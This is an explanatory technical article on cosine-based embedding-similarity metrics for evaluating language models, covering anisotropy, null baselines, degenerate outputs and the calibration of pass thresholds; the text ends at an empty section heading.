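# Embedding-similarity scores for evaluating language models: anisotropy, null baselines and calibration

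## What is an embedding-similarity score?

An embedding-similarity score is a number meant to indicate how similar two texts are in meaning. A computer turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text, and then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which ranges from -1 to 1. Researchers use these scores to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots, because grading then takes little human work. Once someone has written a good answer, called a reference, to each test question, a computer can grade any number of outputs against the references without a human reading them.

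Ragas' *Semantic Similarity*, a page from the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, compares the response "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris." with a reference that contains the same sentence and a second one giving the tower's height as 1000 feet. With OpenAI's model text-embedding-3-small, the score is 0.8151. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what texts with nothing in common usually score with this model. A score of 0.8151 would be a strong result if they usually scored 0.1, but little better than a random sentence's score if they usually scored 0.75. Nothing in the calculation justifies reading the score as "about 80 percent right".

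### From text to vector

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one from Google. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then produces one vector per token. These vectors are contextual, meaning that each depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". Texts with different numbers of tokens have different numbers of vectors, which makes them awkward to compare, so pooling combines each text's vectors into one. Gemini Embedding 2 averages the token vectors, and a final linear step converts the average into 3,072 numbers, whatever the length of the text.

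Other encoders pool differently. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging the token vectors, taking only the first token's vector, taking only the last token's, and combining all of them through a trained attention layer. The simple methods tended to do better than the trained one. In the *Qwen3 Embedding* encoders (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), each token can draw only on the tokens before it. They therefore append an end marker to the text and use its vector, because only the marker can draw on the whole text. *Causal2Vec* (2025) notes that the last vector depends heavily on the words near the end, which can distort the embedding of a long text.

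A language model's internal vectors do not make good embeddings without further training. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared how human raters and the cosines between BERT vectors ranked sentence pairs by similarity. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged BERT vectors scored 0.55 and the first token's vector scored 0.29. An average of older word vectors, which ignore context, did better, at 0.61. After training on sentence pairs with labels such as "contradiction", BERT scored 0.75.

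Sentence-BERT embeds each sentence separately for speed. BERT can also read two sentences together and rate the pair directly, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences that way takes about 65 hours, compared with about five seconds using embeddings. Comparing embeddings is less detailed, because the encoder processes each text without access to the other. On arguments about political topics absent from the training data, the agreement between Sentence-BERT's scores and human ratings was about 7 points lower (out of 100) than for a BERT that read both texts at once.

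### Cosine similarity

For two vectors **a** and **b**, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For **a** = (4, 3) and **b** = (5, 0), the numerator is 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 20/25 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. Doubling **b** to (10, 0), for example, doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the cosine stays at 0.8. The vector (-3, 4) is at a right angle to **a** and has a cosine of 0 with it, while (-4, -3) points the opposite way and has a cosine of -1.

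The formula is also symmetric. Swapping the Eiffel Tower response and its reference would leave the score at 0.8151, even though the response omits a fact in one order and adds one in the other.

An angle of 37 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8, is unremarkable in a plane but would be very rare in hundreds of dimensions if vectors were spread evenly in all directions, because nearly every pair would be close to a right angle. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, gives the cosine's typical deviation from zero in this case as about 1/√*d* for *d* dimensions, which is 0.04 for an encoder with 768. But trained encoders do not spread their vectors evenly, and with some of them unrelated texts have a large positive cosine.

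### Token matching in BERTScore

Older metrics count the words or word sequences that two texts share, and they penalise paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU, a standard overlap metric in machine translation, prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matches with cosines between contextual token vectors, and it skips pooling altogether. Each token in the reference looks for its most similar token in the candidate (the text under evaluation), and the average of these best cosines is the recall *R*. The same search from the candidate's side gives the precision *P*. With reference tokens **x**ᵢ and candidate tokens **y**ⱼ, all scaled to length 1:

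$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a reference has three tokens, a candidate has two, and the cosines between them are these invented values:

| | candidate token 1 | candidate token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| reference token 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| reference token 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
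| reference token 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The best values in the rows are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, so recall is 0.80. The best values in the columns are 0.95 and 0.90, so precision is 0.925, and F1 is about 0.86. Precision is higher than recall because the candidate leaves something out. A single cosine between whole texts can't show this difference. The third reference token has no real counterpart but still contributes 0.55, because every token is matched to its most similar token, however weak the match. Several tokens may share the same match. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones. Because raw scores fall in a narrow range in practice, Zhang and colleagues also offer a version rescaled against random sentence pairs.

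### One cosine for the whole text

SemScore is a simple example of a whole-text score. In *SEMSCORE*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) embed the model's response and the reference separately with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and use the cosine between the two embeddings as the score. They tested it on twelve language models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4, using the models' answers to 252 instructions that ranged from blog post suggestions to coding. Human experts wrote the references. Human raters graded the models' answers from A to D, and Aynetdinov and Akbik compared each model's average grade with its average score.

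SemScore agreed with the human ranking better than eight other metrics did. Its Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings place in the same order, was 0.879, against 0.848 for BERTScore and 0.788 for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric. Twelve models make 66 pairs, of which SemScore reversed four and BERTScore five, so the two metrics differed by only one pair. Two of the twelve models had no training to follow instructions, and every reasonable metric should put them near the bottom. The result supports using SemScore to rank models of very different quality. It does not show what a score of 0.8 means for one answer, although Aynetdinov and Akbik call the metric easily interpretable, saying that values near 1 indicate similar texts and negative values indicate opposite ones.

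That last claim is doubtful. According to Arize's *Embedding distance*, the documentation of another evaluation tool, OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models in practice give no negative values for pairs of natural-language texts. And sentences that contradict each other can score very high. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with a copy that differs by the words "very well". Their cosine with the encoder SONAR is 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raises it to 0.98.

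### What evaluators compare

The reference can be more than a short factual answer. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning about whether a drug caused a side effect with an expert's reasoning on the same case. Other evaluations have no reference, and the score measures how well a model's own answers agree with each other. *ModeX* (2026) draws several answers to one prompt and selects one based on how similar they are to each other. Selecting by embedding cosine worked better than taking a single answer, but generally worse than selecting by counts of shared word sequences.

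A high similarity score is sometimes a bad result. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) averages the cosines over all pairs of a model's answers to the same prompt, so a high value indicates that the model keeps producing much the same text. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) applies the same average to teaching materials and, for each unit, draws model samples of the same size as the human-written set. An encoder that gives high cosines to everything makes a model look better when the score measures closeness to a reference, and more repetitive when it measures diversity. Scoring human texts in the same way reveals part of this effect.

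Some researchers have tried using cosines to detect unsupported claims, assuming that an invented statement will lie far from the correct text. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) includes this method as a baseline on 5,000 test cases. It had an area under the curve of 0.41, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector that read the language model's internal states reached 0.86. Developers can also compare a new version's answer with a stored earlier one, and a low score is a sign that the update may have changed the system's behaviour. FutureAGI's *Semantic similarity*, a vendor's glossary entry, recommends the score for such regression tests but warns that it can be misleading when similar words express different intents.

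### Relatedness, order and pass marks

Evaluators often use the same cosine similarity to judge whether an output is related to its reference, which of two outputs is better, and whether an output is good enough to pass. These uses require the score to have different properties.

To judge whether a score shows that two texts are related, we need to know how unrelated texts score. In the pharmacovigilance study, reasoning texts about different questions scored about 0.30 to 0.40, so a score of 0.8 with the same encoder would be evidence that two texts are related. Without such a baseline, a high score could come from a response about the wrong subject.

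To decide which of two outputs is better, an evaluator needs only the order of the scores, so adding 0.3 to every score would change nothing. Encoders order pairs fairly well, at least when the pairs are short sentences that range from unrelated to nearly identical. Tacheny ran six encoders on 1,379 such pairs, and their rank correlations with human ratings lay between 0.813 and 0.864. The highest belonged to e5-base, even though 82.6 percent of its cosines were 0.8 or more, so inflated values evidently don't prevent good ordering. Results are worse on harder material. In *SEFORA* (2026), which concerns instructors' feedback on student essays, BERTScore and two common sentence encoders correlated with human similarity ratings below 0.3. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only with a phrase describing the task in front of every text. Even a perfect ordering by similarity would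 not rank responses by quality, since a response can be better than the reference or can differ from it in one crucial word.

A pass mark depends on the score's absolute value, so anything arbitrary about the scale affects which pairs pass. On Tacheny's sentence pairs, a pass mark of 0.8 accepts 17.5 percent with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder used in SemScore, and 84.5 percent with gte-base. Human raters scored 24.5 percent of the pairs at 0.8 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

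Software nevertheless encourages fixed pass thresholds. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a cosine grader with a field for one, in a service that the company is now withdrawing. Arize suggests 0.7 as "close enough" for the text-embedding-3 models. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, uses a default of 0.8 in its *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*. One of its examples sets the threshold at 0.6 and compares "The sky is yellow" with the reference "The sky is blue". The pair scores 0.918, which passes and would also pass at the default. LlamaIndex warns that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer, because the measure mainly captures relevance. Both sentences in the example are about the colour of the sky.

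## What do unrelated, nonsensical and empty texts score?

Some encoders give high similarity scores to unrelated texts and to degenerate outputs, which are responses that carry no information about the task, such as random words, a stock phrase or an empty string. These scores vary so much between encoders that a figure means little without the encoder's name.

### Unrelated sentences

In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user reports that even unrelated texts consistently score above 0.68 with text-embedding-ada-002, an encoder older than the text-embedding-3 models. For example, "Recession is happening in the economy." and a botanical description of tulips had a cosine similarity of 0.7007. One reply calls this a known feature of ada-002 and adds that scores from newer models go down to 0. Another offers a rule of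 thumb for ada-002, which treats texts as related above 0.9, unrelated below 0.8 and uncertain in between. This rule would classify the recession and tulip texts as unrelated, but a threshold of 0.7 would classify them as related.

GiliGold, in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, also reports surprisingly high scores from multilingual-e5-large, a multilingual encoder. A sentence about a company's record profits and one about a woman painting a canvas scored 0.748, and two other unrelated pairs of sentences scored 0.756 and 0.760. Pairs of single words scored higher, with 0.793 for "armadillo" and "read" and 0.839 for "glass" and "smelly". This may be partly because GiliGold put the label "query:" in front of every text, as is usual with this encoder, and the shared label makes up much of a one-word input. If the pattern holds beyond these few pairs, a baseline measured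 on full sentences would be too low for one-word answers.

The encoder's developer replied that its scores normally fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 because of a training setting, and that only the order of the scores matters.

These user reports are illustrations. A few hand-picked pairs are enough to refute the assumption that unrelated texts always score near 0, but they can't establish an average. For averages there is a systematic measurement by Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, who ran nineteen encoders on short, mostly English texts from seven datasets and took the mean cosine between random pairs. Ten of the nineteen show the range:

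| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.051 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.907 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 |

GiliGold's examples were not unusual, since random pairs average 0.707 with the same encoder, multilingual-E5-large. With all-mpnet-base, the encoder SemScore uses, random pairs average almost exactly 0. A score of 0.7 from all-mpnet-base is therefore strong evidence that two texts are related, while the same score from multilingual-E5-large is no evidence. An encoder's size doesn't predict its average either. E5-Mistral, with seven billion parameters, has a much higher average than all-MiniLM-L6, with 22 million. BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are language models that were not trained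 to compare texts, and their averages are high because of how such models arrange their vectors.

The encoders differ much less on texts that are alike. Tacheny averaged the gap between the scores that any two of the calibration study's six encoders gave the same pair of texts. The average gap was 0.332 for pairs that human raters found unrelated and 0.080 for near-paraphrases. Every encoder must give identical texts a score of 1, but no similar rule fixes the score for unrelated texts.

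### Keyboard mashing and random words

Nonsense strings can also score high. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a discussion of the encoder gte-large, a user searched with the sentence "The person tells there name." [sic]. The string "rvjxme eogh38ahjf eogaljg ads." scored 0.79, only 0.05 less than "My name is Edward.", which scored 0.84. "What is your name?" scored 0.89, even though it doesn't give a name. Another user repeated the example and got the same results. GiliGold's list has a similar case with multilingual-e5-large, where "ajkshdk" and "here" scored 0.824, more than any of the three pairs of unrelated sentences.

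In the gte-large example the nonsense still came last, but it would have cleared a pass mark of 0.75.

Banerjee, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots*, evaluated a product-support chatbot, built on GPT-3, that answers questions from a network equipment company's documentation. They computed the cosine similarity between the chatbot's answers and references written by human experts, once with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and once with Sentence Transformers, a family of encoders that grew out of Sentence-BERT. They then ran the same test with random words in place of the chatbot's answers.

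| | Chatbot's answers | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder | about 0.64 | about 0.5 |
| Sentence Transformers | about 0.47 | about 0 |

The first column is misleading on its own. Both encoders scored the same chatbot answers, and the Universal Sentence Encoder scored them higher. But its score is only 0.14 above its score for random words, while the other encoder's is 0.47 above.

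The two encoders nevertheless agreed fairly well on which real answers were closer to their references. R² between their scores was 0.7, so one set of scores accounts for 70 percent of the variation in the other. For random words, R² was 0.

Banerjee and colleagues describe the 0.5 as a constant bias of this encoder, but the bias must shrink as texts become more alike, because identical texts score 1 with every encoder. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would therefore lower a perfect match to 0.5.

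### Different meanings in the same format

The level of BERTScore for wrong answers depends on the encoder too. Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, checked this before choosing a metric. A user story is a short statement of what a piece of software is for, in the form "As a [user role], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". Ouf and colleagues assembled 60 pairs of stories: 20 with tiny changes of wording, 20 paraphrases that changed about half the words, and 20 with different meanings. One of the different-meaning pairs sets encrypted storage for document security against compression for storage reduction. The average BERTScores, out of 100, were:

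| Encoder | Tiny changes | Paraphrases | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| bert-base-uncased | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| roberta-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| deberta-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |

The last column shows that a story with the wrong meaning can score above 80. It does not show how unrelated text scores, because all user stories share a template and the different-meaning pairs also share vocabulary. As a result, these pairs scored 50 even on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

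For roberta-large, the default English encoder in the BERTScore software, the score of random sentences can be worked out from the documentation. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023), in *bert-score 0.3.13*, print the same example with and without rescaling against the software's baseline, and F1 drops from 0.959 to 0.759. If rescaling moves the baseline *b* to 0 and leaves 1 where it is, then

$$\frac{0.959-b}{1-b}=0.759,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\approx 0.83.$$

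The precision and recall in the example give the same value. With the default encoder, the software's baseline for random sentence pairs is therefore slightly higher than the average for user stories with different meanings. Both figures are far from 0, but their order means little because they come from different texts.

Ouf and colleagues chose bert-base-uncased because it left the widest gap, 0.25, between the scores of paraphrases and those of texts with different meanings. They then treated scores of 0.9 or more as faithful, 0.66 to 0.9 as adequate paraphrase and 0.65 or less as divergent. The stories that language models wrote from program code averaged about 0.8 for code of up to 200 lines, which counts as adequate. With roberta-large, 0.8 would have been typical of a story with the wrong meaning, so checking the encoder first was clearly worthwhile. The cut-off at 0.65 is fragile,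 though, because it rests on the averages of small groups, and a group that averages 0.60 can easily contain pairs above 0.65.

Choosing the encoder that agrees best with human ratings might not have solved this. The software's maintainers recommend versions of DeBERTa for that purpose, but the related model in this test separated paraphrases from texts with different meanings by only 6 points.

### The same text every time

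A system that ignores its input and always produces the same words should score poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, a study of brain decoding, which tries to recover the language a person is hearing from recordings of brain activity. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The signal is weak, and many decoding systems include a language model that can write plausible sentences with little information from it. A system can therefore score well without recovering anything from the recordings.

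Zhang, Liu and colleagues scored four fixed outputs that used no brain signal. They also computed the word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. A perfect output has a rate of 0.

| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 0.953 |
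| "the" | 0.826 | 0.965 |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 0.997 |

These outputs are almost completely wrong by word error rate, but "the the" gets a higher BERTScore than the roughly 0.84 that earlier work had reported for text decoded from real MEG recordings.

That last comparison is inexact because the 0.84 comes from another publication and the table of fixed outputs doesn't list the encoder used for BERTScore. In the user-story test, changing the encoder moved the average score for different meanings by more than 20 points. If the two brain-decoding scores come from different encoders, "the the" might not score higher when both are measured with the same one. Even so, a score in the 0.80s is poor evidence of decoding, because a constant phrase can score that high.

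Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the scores to the resemblance between short, repetitive and very common fragments and patterns that occur in most sentences. The BERTScore formulas suggest how this resemblance raises scores. If the output is "the", precision is the similarity between that token and its best match in the reference, and most English sentences contain "the". Recall should be low, because every word in the reference is matched to the same token, but the average is still fairly high if the encoder gives high cosines to unrelated tokens.

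Their own evaluation uses a task with a known chance level. The system gets three seconds of brain recording and has to pick the matching audio segment from 1,464 candidates, so random guessing succeeds 0.068 percent of the time. The trained system succeeded 44.4 percent of the time with real recordings and 0.079 percent of the time with random noise in their place.

### Empty text

A model that crashes, refuses or runs out of tokens may return nothing, and an empty string can still score high. In *high score with empty document string*, jdongca2003, a user of the vector database Qdrant, used the encoder bge-small-en to compare documents with a query about counting active residential customers. The best match, "total active lines", scored 0.884, and an empty document came fifth with 0.797. jdongca2003 had expected the empty string to have a vector of zeros and a similarity of 0 with everything.

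The collection also held three full sentences about the Indian ruler Maharana Pratap, but none made the top five, so none scored higher than the empty document. The phrases "email address" and "placeholder", which have little to do with the query, scored 0.823 and 0.814. The empty string therefore scored about the same as other irrelevant text, and the high scores come from the encoder. They do not extend to the whole BGE family, since random pairs average only 0.308 with BGE-large in Parupudi's measurements.

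The empty string gets a vector because the encoder never receives an empty input. Encoders of this type add special tokens to a text before processing it, usually one to mark the start and one to mark the end. For an empty string, the network computes vectors for these markers alone and pools them as usual. BGE encoders use the vector of the first token, which is the start marker, and an encoder that averages would average the two markers. jdongca2003 checked the resulting vector and found that it was not zero. If it had been zero, its cosine similarity to any other vector would have been undefined rather than 0, because the formula divides by the vector's length.

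In BERTScore, the same markers can give an empty candidate a recall above zero. De Langen (2024), in *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore*, notes that the original software allows ordinary tokens to match special ones, so each word of the reference can still be matched to a marker when the candidate has no words. Repro's *Zhang et al. (2020)*, the documentation of a package that wraps the metric, warns of this behaviour, and the package returns 0 instead. De Langen's version excludes the markers from matching by default, so its scores can differ from the original's on ordinary texts as well.

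The maintainers of BERTScore corrected the recall problem in version 0.3.10. The software now prints a warning and sets the raw scores of an empty candidate to 0, as IQraQasim10 found when scoring a set of generated reports (*Warning*, 2023). This rule is sensible, but the single word "the" scored 0.826 in the brain-decoding test, so a system could raise its score a great deal by replacing each empty answer with one meaningless word.

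With a baseline of 0.83, rescaling turns an empty answer's raw score of 0 into (0 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.83), or about −4.9, on a scale where random sentences get 0 and a perfect match gets 1. If 99 answers have a rescaled score of 0.5 and one is empty, the average falls to about 0.45. Evaluators should therefore report the number of empty answers separately, because a few crashes may otherwise be mistaken for a general decline in quality.

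No published study appears to have measured empty text across embedding encoders. The nearest measurement is of COMET, a machine translation metric trained on human ratings to predict a quality rating rather than report a cosine. Under the rating guidelines, an empty translation should get 0, for "no meaning preserved". *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) found positive scores instead, such as 0.335 and 0.392. For most language pairs, about 0.25 percent of the empty lines scored better than a real system's translation of the same sentence, and for German to English one version of the metric reached 1.45 percent. The likely cause is that COMET's training data contained no empty translations rated 0. The scores also varied with the source sentence, although every empty translation is equally bad.

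### Scores by type of output

Rows marked "one pair" or "one query" are illustrative examples from user reports. The last row is a rule in the software, and all other rows are averages. BERTScore values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of output | Encoder or metric | Score | Score of a relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence (one pair) | text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.70 | not given |
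| Unrelated sentence (one pair) | multilingual-e5-large | 0.75 | not given |
| Random sentence pairs | multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | not given |
| Random sentence pairs | all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | not given |
| Keyboard mashing (one query) | gte-large | 0.79 | 0.84 and 0.89 |
| Random words | Universal Sentence Encoder | about 0.5 | about 0.64 (chatbot's answers) |
| Random words | Sentence Transformers | about 0 | about 0.47 (chatbot's answers) |
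| User story with a different meaning | BERTScore, bert-base-uncased | 0.60 | 0.85 (paraphrase) |
| User story with a different meaning | BERTScore, roberta-large | 0.81 | 0.96 (paraphrase) |
| User story with a different meaning | BERTScore, deberta-large | 0.84 | 0.90 (paraphrase) |
| Constant "the the" | BERTScore, encoder not named | 0.868 | about 0.84 (decoded from MEG) |
| Constant "I don't know" | BERTScore, encoder not named | 0.800 | about 0.84 (decoded from MEG) |
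| Empty document (one query) | bge-small-en | 0.797 | 0.884 |
| Empty candidate | BERTScore, current software | 0 by rule | depends on the encoder |

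## Why do the vectors of language models point in similar directions?

Unrelated texts get high cosine similarities when an encoder's vectors all tend towards the same direction. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy, and an even spread isotropy. Anisotropy can refer either to an average direction that all the vectors share or to variance concentrated in a few dimensions. Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about the other.

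### The floor and the average vector

The floor is the average score of a stated baseline, and for random pairs of texts it has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every vector to length 1, which leaves the cosines unchanged, and draw two vectors **u** and **v** independently from the same collection. Let **m** be the collection's average vector. The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, and because the draws are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

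$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{u}]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}]=\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{m}=\|\mathbf{m}\|^2$$

The floor is therefore the squared length of the average vector. *From Internal Representations to Text Quality* (Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) calls this length the resultant length. It is 0 when the directions cancel out and 1 when all the vectors point the same way. A floor of 0.75 implies a length of √0.75, or about 0.87. The floor of 0.707 that Parupudi measured for multilingual-E5-large implies a length of 0.84, and the floor of 0.016 for all-mpnet-base implies 0.13.

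The length of **m** is also the average cosine between a text's vector and the shared direction. Here it is 0.87, so a typical vector lies about 30 degrees from that direction, which is why the literature often describes the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. After subtracting **m**, the remainder of each vector has an average squared length of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and every difference in meaning has to be encoded in that remainder.

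If the vectors were spread evenly over all directions, **m** and the floor would both be zero. The cosines of individual pairs would still vary around 0, with Tacheny's standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. This is because the squares of a unit vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/*d*. A cosine of 0.75 would be about 21 standard deviations above 0.

The identity holds only if both texts come from the same collection. A system that always gives the same answer, with unit vector **c**, has an average score of **c** · **m** against the references, which can be as high as ‖**m**‖. If random pairs average 0.75, a stock phrase whose vector lies along the shared direction would average 0.87, so it would score higher than real human answers to the wrong questions.

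### Two kinds of unevenness

Adding the same component to every vector gives them a shared average direction, which can raise their cosines. For example, two texts with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If both vectors gain a third coordinate of √3, their dot product becomes 3, their lengths become 2, and their cosine rises to 0.75. In general, this change turns a cosine of *c* between unit vectors into (3 + *c*)/4. Opposite vectors go from −1 to 0.5, identical ones stay at 1, and the order of the pairs doesn't change.

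Now suppose the third coordinate is +√3 for half of the texts and −√3 for the rest. Pairs with the same sign score at least 0.5 and pairs with different signs score at most −0.5, whatever their first two coordinates are. If the original vectors are spread evenly, random pairs still average 0, which looks like a perfect floor even though the third coordinate accounts for most of every score. A coordinate like this, with a disproportionate share of the variance, is called a dominant dimension.

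The common measures differ in which of these they detect:

| Measure | What it captures | Shared direction | Concentrated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean random cosine | squared length of the average unit vector | detects it | misses it |
| IsoScore | how evenly the variance fills all directions (1 is perfectly even) | misses it | detects it |
| Variance share of the top dimension | the largest coordinate's part of the total variance | misses it | detects it if it lies along one coordinate |

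IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2022, and the variance share both miss a shared direction because variance measures spread around the average, wherever that average lies. Parupudi computed all three measures for the nineteen encoders, and six of them show how far the measures can diverge:

| Encoder | Mean random cosine | IsoScore | Variance share of top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
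| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.222 | 0.003 |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.002 | 0.150 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.411 |

Multilingual-E5-large has a higher similarity floor than Qwen2.5-7B, yet no coordinate dominates its variance, while a single coordinate holds 15 percent of Qwen's. Parupudi classes multilingual-E5-large as "well spread", which is true of its variance but not of its floor. GPT-2 has both a high floor and a dominant coordinate. Its top coordinate holds over 300 times the 0.0013 share of variance that each of its 768 coordinates would hold if the variance were spread evenly. SFR-Embedding-Mistral has a low IsoScore but no strongly dominant coordinate, so its variance must be concentrated in directions that combine many coordinates.

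Another measure is the share of variance along the single strongest direction. Some researchers subtract the average vector before computing it, but Yusupov and colleagues do not. Without that step, the result for unit vectors can't be lower than the floor, so a shared direction alone is enough to make one direction appear to dominate the variance.

### BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, layer by layer

A transformer computes its token vectors in a stack of layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below using the surrounding tokens. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between random words at every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older network that is not a transformer. Each average used 1,000 randomly chosen word occurrences from sentences in a series of text-similarity competitions.

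In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to close to 1 in layer 12, the last. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages in higher layers, although BERT's average dropped considerably in its last layer. The only isotropic layer in the study was ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector does not depend on its context. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is a by-product of making vectors contextual.

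The study also contains an early null baseline. To measure how much a word's vector changes with context, Ethayarajh took the average cosine between different uses of the same word and subtracted the average for random words in the same layer. This correction can reverse a conclusion. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" suggests that their vectors are nearly the same, but if random words average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than an average pair of random words. After the correction, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more similar to each other than words from different sentences.

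These averages are for single tokens, and pooling can raise them. Suppose that token vectors have length 1, that the average cosine between unrelated tokens is 0.3, and that a text's embedding is the average of ten independent tokens. Averaging keeps the part the vectors share and largely cancels the rest, so the embedding's expected squared length is 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37. The cosine between two unrelated texts is about 0.3/0.37, or 0.81. Tokens in a real text share a context, so less cancels and the increase is smaller.

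### Rare words

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, offered a cause. To predict the next word, a language model turns the preceding text into a vector **h**, the hidden state. Each word *k* in the vocabulary has its own vector **w**ₖ and gets the score **w**ₖ · **h**, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities *p*ₖ. Training then adjusts the vectors to make the correct word more probable. With step size η, the adjustment is

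$$\mathbf{w}_k \leftarrow \mathbf{w}_k+\eta(1-p_k)\,\mathbf{h}\ \text{ for the correct word},\qquad \mathbf{w}_k\leftarrow\mathbf{w}_k-\eta\,p_k\,\mathbf{h}\ \text{ for every other word.}$$

The correct word's vector moves towards the hidden state **h**, and all the others move away. A rare word is hardly ever the correct one, so its vector moves almost entirely away from hidden states. These movements would cancel if the hidden states surrounded the origin. Gao and colleagues prove that some direction leads away from all the hidden states exactly when the origin lies outside their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. They argue that the origin is almost certain to lie outside the hull in practice because of layer normalization, which gives each vector's coordinates a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. The vectors of rare words, which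 make up most of a vocabulary, then all drift in the same direction.

In a transformer that Gao and colleagues trained to translate English into German, almost any two word vectors had a positive cosine, whereas vectors from the older method Word2Vec lay on all sides of the origin. Adding a penalty on the average cosine between word vectors improved translation between the two languages by about one BLEU point in each direction. This gain suggests that the crowding does some harm, but it doesn't help identify the cause.

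The argument also applies only to the fixed table of word vectors that the model uses at its input and output. It does not by itself explain why contextual vectors many layers later should share a direction.

Word frequency does affect that table in other ways. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed word vectors through the later stages of training and measured how far each moved from its own average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of next-word predictors, frequent words stayed closer to their average, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, which learns to fill in hidden words and is trained on a deliberately balanced mix of languages, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. The effect of frequency evidently depends on the training task,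 the data or both. Bernas and colleagues also found that a few directions extracted from the models' activations received an unusually large share of the training signal compared with control sets of the same size. This fits the idea that training strengthens directions a model already uses.

### A few dominant dimensions

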